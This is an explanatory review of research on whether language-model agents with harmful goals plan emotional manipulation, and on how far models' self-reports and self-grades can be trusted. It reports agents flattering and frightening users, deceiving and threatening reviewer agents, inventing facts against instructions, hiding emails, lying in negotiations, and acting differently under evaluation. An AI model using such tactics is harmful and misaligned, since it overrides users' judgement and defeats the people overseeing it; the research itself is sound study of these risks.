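# Strategic manipulation by language-model agents with harmful goals, and the reliability of their self-critiques

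## What counts as strategic manipulation, and what counts as a self-critique?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on very large amounts of human writing. Companies first offered these models mainly as chatbots, which answer a question and then stop. They now also run them as agents, which take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or running software tools, to reach a goal. Many agents deal directly with people, and their goals do not always serve those people. An operator may write a harmful goal into the instructions, or harm may be a convenient means to an ordinary task. Researchers study whether such agents plan their use of persuasion and emotional manipulation, whether what they write about the risk of detection matches what they do, and how far anyone can trust a model's judgment of its own conduct.

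### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model passes it a text containing its instructions and a record of everything so far. The model writes out its reasoning, known as its reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then issues a tool call, a command that the software carries out, such as opening a file or sending a message. The software adds the result to the text and the loop starts again. The model does not change between passes, so anything the agent carries forward has to be in that text or in notes it has saved. Some systems delete old reasoning, so an agent that has to explain an earlier action can no longer read the reasoning it wrote at the time.

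In an invented case, an insurance company runs an agent that sells life insurance by chat. A retired woman with no debts and no dependants writes in about her home policy and mentions that her brother died in the spring. Life insurance mainly protects people who rely on the holder's income. Nobody relies on hers, so she does not need it. The agent opens her customer record, reasons about what to write, sends a message and receives her reply as the next result.

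An assigned harmful goal is one that harms the user or a third party and that somebody wrote into the agent's instructions. The agent has such a goal if the company tells it to sell the policy to everyone, including people who have no use for it. Manipulation is unprompted when the agent adopts it as a means to its task without being told to manipulate. This happens if the company asks only for as many sales as possible by Friday and the agent starts frightening customers to get them.

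An operator can assign a harmful goal and leave the method open, so a model may choose to manipulate in pursuit of a goal it was given. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared this case with explicit instructions to manipulate. In one condition, the experimenters told the model to use specific manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal. In another, they gave it a covert goal without mentioning the cues, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. A model that manipulated in the second condition chose the method itself, but the experimenters still supplied the hidden goal, so the result does not directly apply to an agent given an honest task.

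### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Suppose the insurance agent tells the woman what the policy costs, what it pays out and what a funeral in her town usually costs. This is persuasion, the attempt to change someone's mind with reasons and evidence that the person can inspect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, adds that the person can also reject those reasons. She may still make a poor purchase, because honest persuasion can end badly when the person lacks a relevant fact. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal but does not know about the child's allergy.

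Now suppose the agent falsely tells the customer that a new law requires everyone over 65 to hold life insurance. This is deception, which means deliberately creating a false belief. The agent could also deceive her with a true statement, by writing that many customers her age bought the policy this month and omitting that nearly all of them support a spouse.

Manipulation is covert influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement to serve the manipulator's goal. It includes deception, but some forms leave the target's beliefs accurate. For example, an agent might show a customer an extravagant insurance policy first so that the ordinary one looks cheap. She knows the correct price of both but still judges them less well than she would have on her own.

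Emotional manipulation exploits a person's feelings, for example through fear, guilt, flattery or false reassurance. The agent might keep bringing up her brother's death and suggest that a caring aunt would not leave her niece with the bills, which the niece might really face. El-Sayed and colleagues note that exploiting someone's emotions need not give them a false belief, so a fact-checker could find nothing false in such a conversation.

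Both Google DeepMind papers use "persuasion" as the umbrella term and call its honest form "rational persuasion", whereas Simon uses "persuasion" only for the honest form. The narrower use is less confusing. Real conversations mix honest persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and also shames the client's body.

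### A working definition and its disputed edges

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes the definition that much of this research builds on. Under this definition, an AI system manipulates if it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change a person or another agent, and does so intentionally and covertly. An incentive exists when a behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training. If the insurance company rewarded its model for every sale during training, the model had an incentive to change customers' minds. A system has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this describes behaviour and implies nothing about the system's inner life or moral status. A system is covert to the extent that the person is unaware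 of the specific ways it is trying to change them.

The paper acknowledges a technical difficulty with the words "as if". For any behaviour *x*, we can define an objective *f* with *f*(*x*) = 1 and *f*(*y*) = 0 for every other behaviour *y*, so any system looks as if it were pursuing such an objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, allowing only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. An agent that pressured one grieving customer once and otherwise wrote at random would need an objective as long and specific as the behaviour itself, so it probably does not count as strategic manipulation. The very short objective "make the sale" fits an agent that pressures grieving customers in hundreds of conversations.

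Covertness is the most contested part. Carroll and colleagues treat people who know about an influence and assent to it as persuaded, and people who give way without assenting as coerced. Guilt trips fit neither description well. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that a person can recognise a guilt trip and still be its victim. They would keep covertness as a useful proxy but not as a strict requirement. Robert Noggle raises the same problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Nagging and peer pressure are hard to overlook, yet most people would call them manipulative. Noggle sorts the main theories into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, and as pressure short of coercion.

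Some philosophers answer that the manipulator's purpose must be hidden, even if the influence is visible. Noggle doubts that this holds in general, since a teenager who nags for a new phone has an obvious purpose. But it holds for most of the cases that matter with AI agents. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines *AI manipulation* as covertly steering what a user believes, feels or decides toward a goal the user does not know about. The insurance customer can feel the guilt, and even resent it, without knowing that the agent has instructions to sell to people who do not need the product.

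Whether emotional appeals count as manipulation is also disputed, because many seem legitimate. Graphic warnings about smoking work through fear and may tell the viewer nothing new, but few people call them manipulative. One test, which Noggle proposed in the 1990s, is whether the emotion is appropriate to the situation. Fear of lung cancer is appropriate when someone is deciding whether to smoke. It would be inappropriate for someone to feel heavy guilt about skipping life insurance because of a niece who doesn't depend on it. How much guilt is appropriate remains a matter of judgement, and some philosophers hold that manipulation has no sharp boundary. Anyone who labels conversations as manipulative or innocent will therefore face cases on which reasonable people disagree.

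Harm is not part of the definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues leave it out because some covert influence is arguably good for people, and because deciding which changes in belief are harmful quickly becomes political. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which damages a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, such as lost money. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm but only sometimes causes outcome harm. A failed attempt still counts as manipulation.

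### Five marks of strategy

An agent can manipulate someone without a strategy, for instance by happening to write something frightening. Five observable signs indicate that manipulation is strategic.

The agent makes a plan before it speaks. In the insurance case, it might decide in its reasoning to raise the funeral first and the niece second, and then send messages that follow that order. It also has a model of what this particular target believes, fears and wants. The agent has to choose tactics that fit the customer, and knowing that she is bereaved is not enough for that. It might use guilt about her niece with her, flattery with a vain customer, and alarming statistics with an anxious one.

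A strategic agent also revises its approach after a failure, which shows up over several turns. When the woman replies that funerals do not worry her, the agent drops the subject and tries another approach, whereas a fixed script would repeat itself. El-Sayed and colleagues see this as one reason conversational AI differs from older media, since a system can adjust its manipulation to the user's replies in real time. Finally, a strategic agent responds to the risk of detection and penalties. If the company announces that it will audit chats and cancel any sale that leads to a complaint, the agent applies less pressure or applies it less visibly.

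These marks come in degrees, and an agent may show only some of them. They indicate that behavior is strategic, but not that it is manipulative. A conscientious doctor who wants a reluctant patient to take a necessary medicine also plans the conversation, considers the patient's worries and changes approach when an argument fails. Behavior counts as strategic manipulation only if it is both planned and manipulative in the sense above.

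Fluent manipulative text does not by itself demonstrate any of the five. Carroll and colleagues point out that models learn to imitate human manipulation when their training data contain examples of it, and the internet contains a great deal of sales copy, propaganda and fraudulent email. A model trained on thousands of high-pressure sales letters can write another without having a plan for the customer or knowing who she is.

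Methods that score text cannot show whether manipulation is strategy or habit. Akbulut and colleagues count how many of a model's responses contain at least one of eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. This count is a sound measure of how manipulative the text is, but a sales letter copied word for word from an old manual would score as highly as one written strategically. To tell habit from strategy, an experimenter has to change something, such as the customer, and see whether the tactics change with it.

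### Four kinds of evidence

The reasoning trace is the easiest evidence to read. It can show an explicit plan, along with the agent's notes about the target. But the model wrote the trace, and it can give reasons that had little to do with its action. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a trace reports the considerations that produced the action. A less obvious source of unreliability is biased reasoning, in which the model reads the evidence selectively to justify continuing on its chosen course. The insurance agent might treat one remark about the niece as proof that the customer "wants to protect her family" and ignore everything else she has written.

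Behaviour means the messages the agent sends and the tools it runs. It does not depend on the agent's own account, and it is what affects people. But different causes can produce the same message. If the agent mentions the dead brother in a single conversation, the cause could be a careful plan, a habit picked up in training, or clumsy sympathy.

Resampling helps to separate such causes. An experimenter takes a transcript, goes back to a chosen point, usually edits something, and runs the model again from there. Suppose the experimenter runs the next turn 100 times with the customer's remark about her brother and 100 times without it. If the agent brings up family guilt in 70 runs with the remark and 15 without it (the figures are invented), the remark raised the rate of that tactic by 55 percentage points. The experimenter needs many runs because models choose their words partly at random,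 so the result of a single rerun could be due to chance. The experimenter can also remove the sentence in the reasoning trace that states the plan and check whether the agent still carries out the plan. If it does, that sentence probably did not cause the action, although the model may have reached the same idea again by another route. If a clumsy edit leaves a transcript that no longer makes sense, the model may be reacting to the incoherence instead of the intended change.

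The last kind of evidence comes from inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, usually called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether, for example, the model is processing a statement that it represents as false. A probe may detect something that appears in neither the trace nor the messages. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers alter the activations and observe whether the behaviour changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

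Carroll and colleagues draw on a test of intent that Henry Ashton modelled on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. One kind of evidence is seldom enough, because an outside observer can easily establish the first two conditions, but foresight and benefit would be easier to establish with access to the system's objective and its model of the world.

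### Self-reports and self-grading

A self-critique is any verdict by a model on its own conduct, and there are two different kinds. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about what it did, believed or intended. Self-grading is a model's scoring or approval of its own action or output. If a supervisor at the insurance company asks the agent whether it used the brother's death to pressure the customer, the answer is a self-report. If the supervisor asks it to rate the conversation for fairness from 1 to 10, or has it approve each message before it is sent, the agent is grading itself.

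Reports about actions, reports about intentions, and grades need different checks and go wrong for different reasons. An investigator can compare a report about actions with the log. A false report may be concealment, but it may equally be a guess, particularly if the software has already deleted the reasoning that the question is about. Reports about intentions are harder to check because no log records an intention, so investigators have to rely on the four kinds of evidence above. A grade has to be compared with an outside standard, such as the ratings of people who read the same conversation, because an agent can describe every message accurately and still rate itself too highly.

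Self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the rater's own, is a possible source of error in grading. To test for it, an experimenter asks a model to rate the same action twice, once presented as something the model has just done and once as someone else's work, and compares the scores. Because the action is identical, its quality cannot explain a consistent gap between the scores.

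### Simulated users, judges and evaluation awareness

Experimenters cannot ethically let an agent talk real pensioners into buying worthless insurance, so many use language models as a simulated user, which plays the human side of the conversation, and a judge, which scores or labels the result. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a simple version. One model tries to persuade, a second holds an initial belief and responds, and a third, which takes no part in the conversation, assesses whether the persuader's messages contain an attempt to persuade.

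*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a profile of personality traits, psychological vulnerabilities and habits. In each of four turns, the model under test writes a private thought and a visible reply, and the simulated user sees only the reply. The judge reads both and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. Reading the private thoughts lets the judge look for hidden purposes, but it also makes the score depend partly on text that nobody has shown to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

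These arrangements are cheap and fast, and they allow thousands of conversations that would be impossible with volunteers. But a simulated user can only show how a language model responds to pressure. Akbulut and colleagues regard this as a basic limit, because manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their mind. Judges also make mistakes, so careful studies compare their judgments with people's. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, and more from experts, for this comparison.

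Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert assessment, notes that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real customer, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and act harmfully because the story seems to call for it. A reasoning trace sometimes shows this awareness, but a trace that never mentions a test does not rule it out.

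## Do agents that are told to pursue a harmful goal plan how to manipulate?

Several research groups have tested for strategic manipulation by instructing an agent to pursue a harmful goal and letting it choose its tactics against a simulated user or another agent. The agents wrote plans, adapted some of their tactics to the target and were more successful when they planned. But the experimenters often asked for the plan or told the agent the target's weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how much of the strategy came from the agent.

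### Agents with and without a planning step

Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, had AI assistants advise simulated users on eight decisions. These ranged from minor ones, such as what to eat for lunch, to serious ones, such as whether to put savings into stocks, move abroad for a job or report unethical behaviour at work. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the conversations, and each simulated user had a short personality description. In 80% of the conversations, the assistant had instructions to help. In the other 20%, it had instructions to steer users towards a decision that was "not optimal for them" and contradicted their own goals, with no guidance on how to do this.

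In one conversation, the user feels a strong pull to report misconduct at work and compares this with the integrity of their father, who worked in motor racing. The assistant first compliments the father. It then asks the user to imagine that the report backfires and they are seen as a troublemaker, get no more opportunities and perhaps lose their job. Finally, it offers a less confrontational course as the way to protect the user's career, and mentions the user's dog and love of Formula 1. Pi and colleagues label the three steps flattery, inducing anxiety and reassurance, behaviours psychologists use to measure emotional manipulation in people.

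Retaliation against whistleblowers is a real risk that an honest adviser would also mention. The conversation is manipulative because the assistant raises the risk to defeat the user's goal and disguises that purpose as concern. It is less clear how strategic the manipulation is. The compliment is some evidence of strategy because it fits this user, whose reason for reporting was the father's example. Mentioning the dog is weaker evidence, because the assistant could insert a detail from the personality description it had without any idea of what would move this person. Fear of losing a job is the obvious appeal to make to any potential whistleblower.

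Comparisons across many conversations are more informative. Pi and colleagues varied two things. Some harmful assistants wrote a plan before they spoke, while others simply replied. Some could make only one recommendation, while others heard the user's reaction and then made a second, adjusted one. The paper's discussion of planning reports that users accepted the harmful advice in 36% of cases, compared with 15%. A reader could easily take this gap for the effect of planning, but both figures come from assistants that planned. They compare two recommendations with one, as the full results show:

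| Share of simulated users who accepted | One recommendation | Two recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant did not plan | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Assistant planned | 14.7% | 35.8% |

Planning raised acceptance from 2.1% to 14.7% in the shorter conversations and from 5.6% to 35.8% in the longer ones. That is a six- to sevenfold increase, whereas a second recommendation raised acceptance about two and a half times. Pi and colleagues say that planning is especially effective when the conversation lasts an extra turn, which is true in percentage points (a gain of 30 versus 13), but the proportional effect was about the same at both lengths.

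Assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user's goal outright, and the users often noticed and refused. Assistants with a plan commonly agreed with the user at first, then dwelt on the drawbacks of the user's choice and gradually introduced the alternative. Both groups had the same assigned goal, so the planning step probably caused the difference in tactics.

The plans are harder to interpret. Pi and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words linked to framing in 79% of plans and words linked to emotional appeals in 51%. The framing list includes "risk" and "opportunity", which would also appear in an honest adviser's plan. The extracts they quote are less ambiguous, since several include a named tactic from social psychology and instructions for when to use it. But some of these plans are generic, with branches for whatever the user might want. They show the first mark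 of strategy, a plan made before speaking, but give little evidence of the second, a model of the particular target.

Pi and colleagues ran this small study at a hackathon (a short research competition), and both models are now several generations old. The table of acceptance rates has no margins of error. Asking for a plan also gives a model more text to work from, which might make any answer more convincing, harmful or not. A stricter test would give the assistant a plan written for a different user. If acceptance stayed just as high, the benefit would come from planning in general rather than from tailoring the plan to the user.

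The effect of a second recommendation is relevant to another sign of planning, which is whether an agent revises its approach after a failure. A second recommendation lets an assistant respond to an objection, but it also gives the assistant another chance to persuade, and the acceptance rates do not separate these two effects. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simulated New York City, where hostile agents try to steer other agents off their routes. Of the targets that at first rejected a malicious suggestion, 84.6% eventually gave in, and longer conversations were associated with higher rates of manipulation. But the length of a conversation depended partly on how it was going, since a target that is already wavering may keep talking. Pi and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the length themselves.

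### Changing tactics during a conversation

Yue and colleagues ran a much larger test on newer models. Their benchmark, CogManip, has 1,000 scenarios divided equally among emotional support, choices close to the edge of a rule, public controversies, purchases and life planning. Thirteen models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, each played the assistant in every scenario, producing 13,000 four-turn conversations.

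The 15 strategies the judge looks for fall into three groups. Six distort information or judgement: inventing facts, claiming false authority, defending a refuted claim, denying what the user knows to be true, blurring concepts, and blaming a problem on the user's oversensitivity. Five target the user's feelings: echoing a user's mistaken view, excessive flattery or empathy, false urgency, encouraging dependence on the assistant, and emotional blackmail. The last four hide the assistant's position or aims: bluffing, conceding a minor point to win the major one, pretending to share the user's goal, and posing as neutral.

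The judge scored each conversation out of 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Four models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. The most common strategies were excessive flattery or empathy, pretending to share the user's goal and posing as neutral, each averaging above 3. The judge never found a model defending a refuted claim or denying what the user knew to be true. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training heavily penalises these blunt tactics but leaves subtler ones in place.

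These totals are not rates of manipulation, and the scoring instructions favored finding it. The judge was told not to give a zero lightly and to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the private thoughts showed a purpose behind it. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.459, so one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.459² ≈ 0.21). The gaps between models are more reliable than the totals because every model faced the same scenarios and the same judge. Each of the top four models differed significantly from each of the other nine.

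The four high scorers were also among the five strongest models on Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, so greater general ability may make this kind of manipulation easier. It does not make it inevitable, since the fifth model, GPT-5.4, scored much lower for manipulation.

The models in CogManip planned, considered the user's weaknesses and reviewed their approach each turn. These are three signs of strategy, but the prompt required all of them. It included a hidden performance target, a description labelled as the user's vulnerabilities, and instructions to write down the user's current state, whether the last strategy had worked and what to try next. The models' responses therefore can't show that they would have planned without being told to.

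The prompt left the choice of tactics to the model, and they varied with the topic and the stage of the conversation. Flattery and dependence were most common in emotional support, while invented facts and false authority appeared more in purchases, public controversies and life planning. Blurred concepts and agreement with the user's mistakes came mostly in the early turns, invented facts and false authority in the middle, and dependence and emotional blackmail towards the end. Yue and colleagues read this as a staged process in which the model first defines the issue, then shapes what the user knows, and finally applies emotional pressure.

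That reading goes a little beyond the evidence. The scoring rules may account for part of the order, because they count withholding a concrete solution for two or more turns as a sign of encouraging dependence, and this cannot show up in the first turn. A fixed script that always moved from agreement to pressure would produce the same averages. Ruling that out would require resampling the later turns with a changed user reply.

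Yue and colleagues varied the goal in 4,000 further conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. In some, they told the model to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, and in others to push for a particular outcome, such as a specific choice, a longer conversation or greater dependence. With the outcome goals, DeepSeek-V3.2's average score rose by 0.70 for encouraging dependence and by 0.36 for emotional blackmail. With the benign instruction, the same scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. How well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4 barely changed.

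DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics therefore depended on its goal. The rise in emotional blackmail is more telling than the rise in dependence, because none of the outcome goals asked for emotional blackmail. Increasing dependence was one of the goals, so that rise may be simple compliance. The judge may also mistake cautious wording for harmful manipulation. Yue and colleagues accept that this could explain why DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for posing as neutral and blurring concepts rose under the benign instruction.

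### Influence over another agent

Agents increasingly review one another's work, so a manipulative agent may target another agent. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) built three settings in which one agent needs a reviewer agent to approve something the reviewer should reject. In one, an operations agent wants a compliance agent to pass a tool that scores employees on their Slack activity for use in performance reviews, although nobody has done the required data-protection assessment. The other two involve code with a security or accuracy flaw and a scientific report that departs from its registered plan.

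Smith and colleagues told the first agent to do whatever it took to get approval, and assigned it persuasion, deception or coercion as its method. Their "persuasion" covers arguments, information and framing, so it is broader than the sense used here and includes some manipulation. Coercion means threatening or imposing negative consequences. Six models played the first agent and three played the reviewer. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the approval rate, compared with runs in which the agent simply presented its request.

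| Assigned method | All runs | Only runs that used the method as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +31.2 | +35.5 |
| Persuasion | +18.9 | +17.7 |
| Coercion | +5.7 | +15.0 |

The increases are partly due to persistence, because an agent with an assigned method could continue after a rejection, for up to four messages, while a comparison run ended with the reviewer's first decision. This inflates all three figures but does not explain why deception beat the other methods, which had the same extra chances. The two coercion figures differ mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, refused in 95% of its coercion runs. Further analysis by Smith and colleagues suggests that the higher coercion figure overstates what coercion achieves.

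Deception also worked best when the agents were equals. In a scheduling task, two agents each had to find a meeting time for their own user, and one compromise slot always suited both. Agents told to deceive got their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, compared with 36.3% for agents told to persuade and 2.7% for agents that negotiated normally. The agents told to persuade often held out too long, and 34.9% of their negotiations ended without a meeting.

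In the coercion runs, Smith and colleagues did not tell the agent what leverage it had. The agent had to find out by calling ordinary-looking status tools, which might reveal, for example, that a young researcher's tenure depended on the report. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and in 64% to 91% of runs they used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person. Finding out what someone stands to lose and then threatening it is evidence that the agent had a model of the situation, although an agent ordered to coerce someone would be expected to look for leverage.

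The threats did little to win approval. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and no reviewer who approved a request gave a threat as the reason. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these settings, won approval in 18% of its coercion runs, as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98%. An agent concerned only with approval would have had good reason to drop the threats. The agents that kept making them were following their assigned method, so they seem to have been obeying instructions more than strategizing.

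The persuasion runs, by contrast, often contained false claims, even though the prompt forbade the agent to invent facts. A false claim appeared in 57% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the agent only presented its request. Some of the gap must arise because an agent that argues for longer has more chances to get something wrong, and some false claims may be mistakes. Even so, the agents broke the rule against inventing facts much more often when they had a reason to win, which obedience to that rule cannot explain.

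### Obedience and inclination

The main objection to all of these experiments is that they show an agent can manipulate users and will obey instructions to do so, but not whether it would manipulate them while doing honest work. Smith and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier research on persuasion between models. That research gave the models persuader roles, so in their view it showed instruction-following rather than independent strategy. Their own prompts name a method, so much of their evidence is open to the same criticism.

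The objection is correct, but it matters less for some risks. A fraudster who uses an agent to defraud pensioners only needs it to be able and willing to follow instructions. The agent's own inclination to manipulate matters when someone gives it an honest task, because it might manipulate people along the way.

One reply is that obedience does not explain the choice of tactics. The harmful assistants that Pi and colleagues tested all had the same goal, which named no tactics, yet those that planned were subtler than those that did not. The instruction explains why they worked against the user, but not why they agreed with the user first. This is a good reply to the view that an assigned goal can produce only mechanical compliance, but it does not show that the models would have chosen the goal.

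*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the behaviour can involve calculation. In one of its six settings, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, so an agent can gain tokens by exaggerating. The experimenters then added a penalty for misstatement. When the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by lying, the five reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) almost stopped lying, which is one sign of strategy. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, lied about as often as before.

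Zaman and colleagues also found that models differ in which instructions they will follow. In another setting, an assistant sorts a product manager's email under a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, count against its performance. The experimenters measured how much more often the assistant buried those messages than others, using prompts that ranged from forbidding this to openly permitting it. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried them more often under any prompt, and GPT-5.5 did not do so even with permission. With permission, the other four models buried them 25 to 72 percentage points more often than other messages. Llama 3.3 70B buried them about 20 points more often even when the prompt forbade it.

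Some models refuse an instruction that others follow, so obedience reveals something about a model, but not a general inclination to manipulate. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated in each of five settings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For example, the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product. With only six models, each comparison is rough, but a strong common trait should still have been visible.

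Akbulut and colleagues compared the effect of a covert goal with that of explicit instructions to manipulate, using conversations with simulated users about public policy. The model's replies contained a manipulative cue 1.9% of the time in a control condition, 22.3% when the model had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and 64.5% when it was explicitly told to use such cues. The covert goal alone therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points, and the instructions for another 42.

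### Simulated users and real people

A second objection is that simulated users may not give in or resist in the same situations as real people. In CogManip, Yue and colleagues told the model playing the user that it had a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant touched on one of the user's weaknesses, which partly determined the result in advance. Not much can safely be concluded, then, from their finding that users resisted less as manipulation scores rose (a correlation of −0.89). The same judge also gave both scores in a single reading of each conversation, so rating a conversation as manipulative could easily have led it to give a low score for resistance as well.

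Pi and colleagues gave their simulated users no such instruction to waver. Even so, acceptance rates of 15% or 36% should be used only to compare the experimental conditions, not to estimate how many people would follow the advice. This objection applies less to Smith and colleagues, whose targets were meant to be AI agents.

Simulated users can also change how the manipulator behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced them with real people, the share of replies containing a manipulative cue fell by more than half, from 64.5% to 30.3% with explicit instructions and from 22.3% to 8.8% with only a covert goal. They attribute the difference to how real and simulated participants interact with the model. Tests with simulated users overstated the rate of manipulation, at least for this model and subject.

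## Does planned manipulation work better on real people?

Language models with a hidden harmful aim can change what real people believe and choose, but it is much less clear whether an explicit strategy helps. When researchers gave one manipulative agent a list of psychological tactics and another only the aim, the two did about equally well. Both agents reasoned about the person before replying, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much planning itself contributes.

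### A hidden aim with and without tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 participants. Each person made three hypothetical decisions, either all financial or all emotional. The financial decisions were which fitness tracker, weight-loss medication and online clothes shop to choose. The emotional decisions were how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

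Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a product with a low initial price but a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. For the emotional problems, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the four options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. GPT-4o played all three agents and knew each participant's personality scores. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The second agent had a hidden aim of steering the participant toward one of the three harmful options. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points for that option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. The third agent had the same aim and rewards, plus a list of manipulation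 tactics from psychological research.

| Agent | Financial: shifted to a harmful option | Financial: shifted to the good option | Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional: shifted to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Harmful shifts include moves from one harmful option to another. Many people made harmful shifts after talking to the neutral agent, so the effect of the hidden aim is the gap between the first two rows: 33 percentage points for financial decisions and about 30 for emotional ones. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden aim), which would make the financial gap about 27 points.

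Harmful shifts were more common in financial decisions, even with the neutral agent. Compared with that agent, the hidden aim had about the same harmful effect in both domains. Sabour and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people are easier to manipulate in financial decisions, perhaps because they trust an AI system to be objective about numbers.

The list of tactics changed the rate of harmful shifts by less than two percentage points. With only about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 13 points either way, so the tactics could have noticeably raised or lowered the rate without the trial detecting it. The agent with tactics moved ratings of individual options further than the agent without them in financial decisions, but less far in emotional ones.

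### Why the tactics added so little

Even without the list, the agent was fairly sophisticated. It was prompted to reason about the participant's beliefs, desires, emotions and vulnerabilities, and then choose a strategy. GPT-4o had presumably learned the standard tactics from its training data, so the list probably added little. The agent with the list mostly used gentle methods anyway. Its most common tactic was making the user feel good, which it did in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. It used guilt trips in 5% and 2%, respectively.

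Tactics may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. When Sabour and colleagues asked people for their general impressions of the financial agents, 29% of those who had met the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who had met the agent with only a hidden aim. The groups were small, so the difference is only a few people, but it is consistent with textbook tactics making some people suspicious.

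People may also put up little resistance to an AI system to begin with. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many assumed that an AI has no real opinion or a fixed one, so they saw little point in arguing. If the same was true of the people making purchases, there would have been less resistance for manipulative tactics to overcome. But the exercise question is trivial, and nobody has shown that people behave this way when their own money is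 at stake.

These results suggest that an investigator should look for an agent's hidden aim more than for its tactics. An agent whose instructions or reasoning trace contain no recognisable tactic may still be about as harmful as one that names its tactics. Planning may still matter, since it raised simulated users' acceptance of harmful advice six- to sevenfold. The trial by Sabour and colleagues cannot show whether it has the same effect on people, because every manipulative agent in the trial planned its replies.

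### Belief change in everyday conversations

For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. For most participants, the model had one of five kinds of hidden incentive: making the user dependent on it, putting productivity before wellbeing, extracting personal data, selling something or shaping the user's opinions. Each incentive had a harmful and a benign version. Others talked to a neutral assistant. In each group, the model had a profile of some participants but not others.

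Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. One such statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The ratings changed by an average of about 16 points. This average counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to the neutral assistant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation. With direction included, the median change was close to zero.

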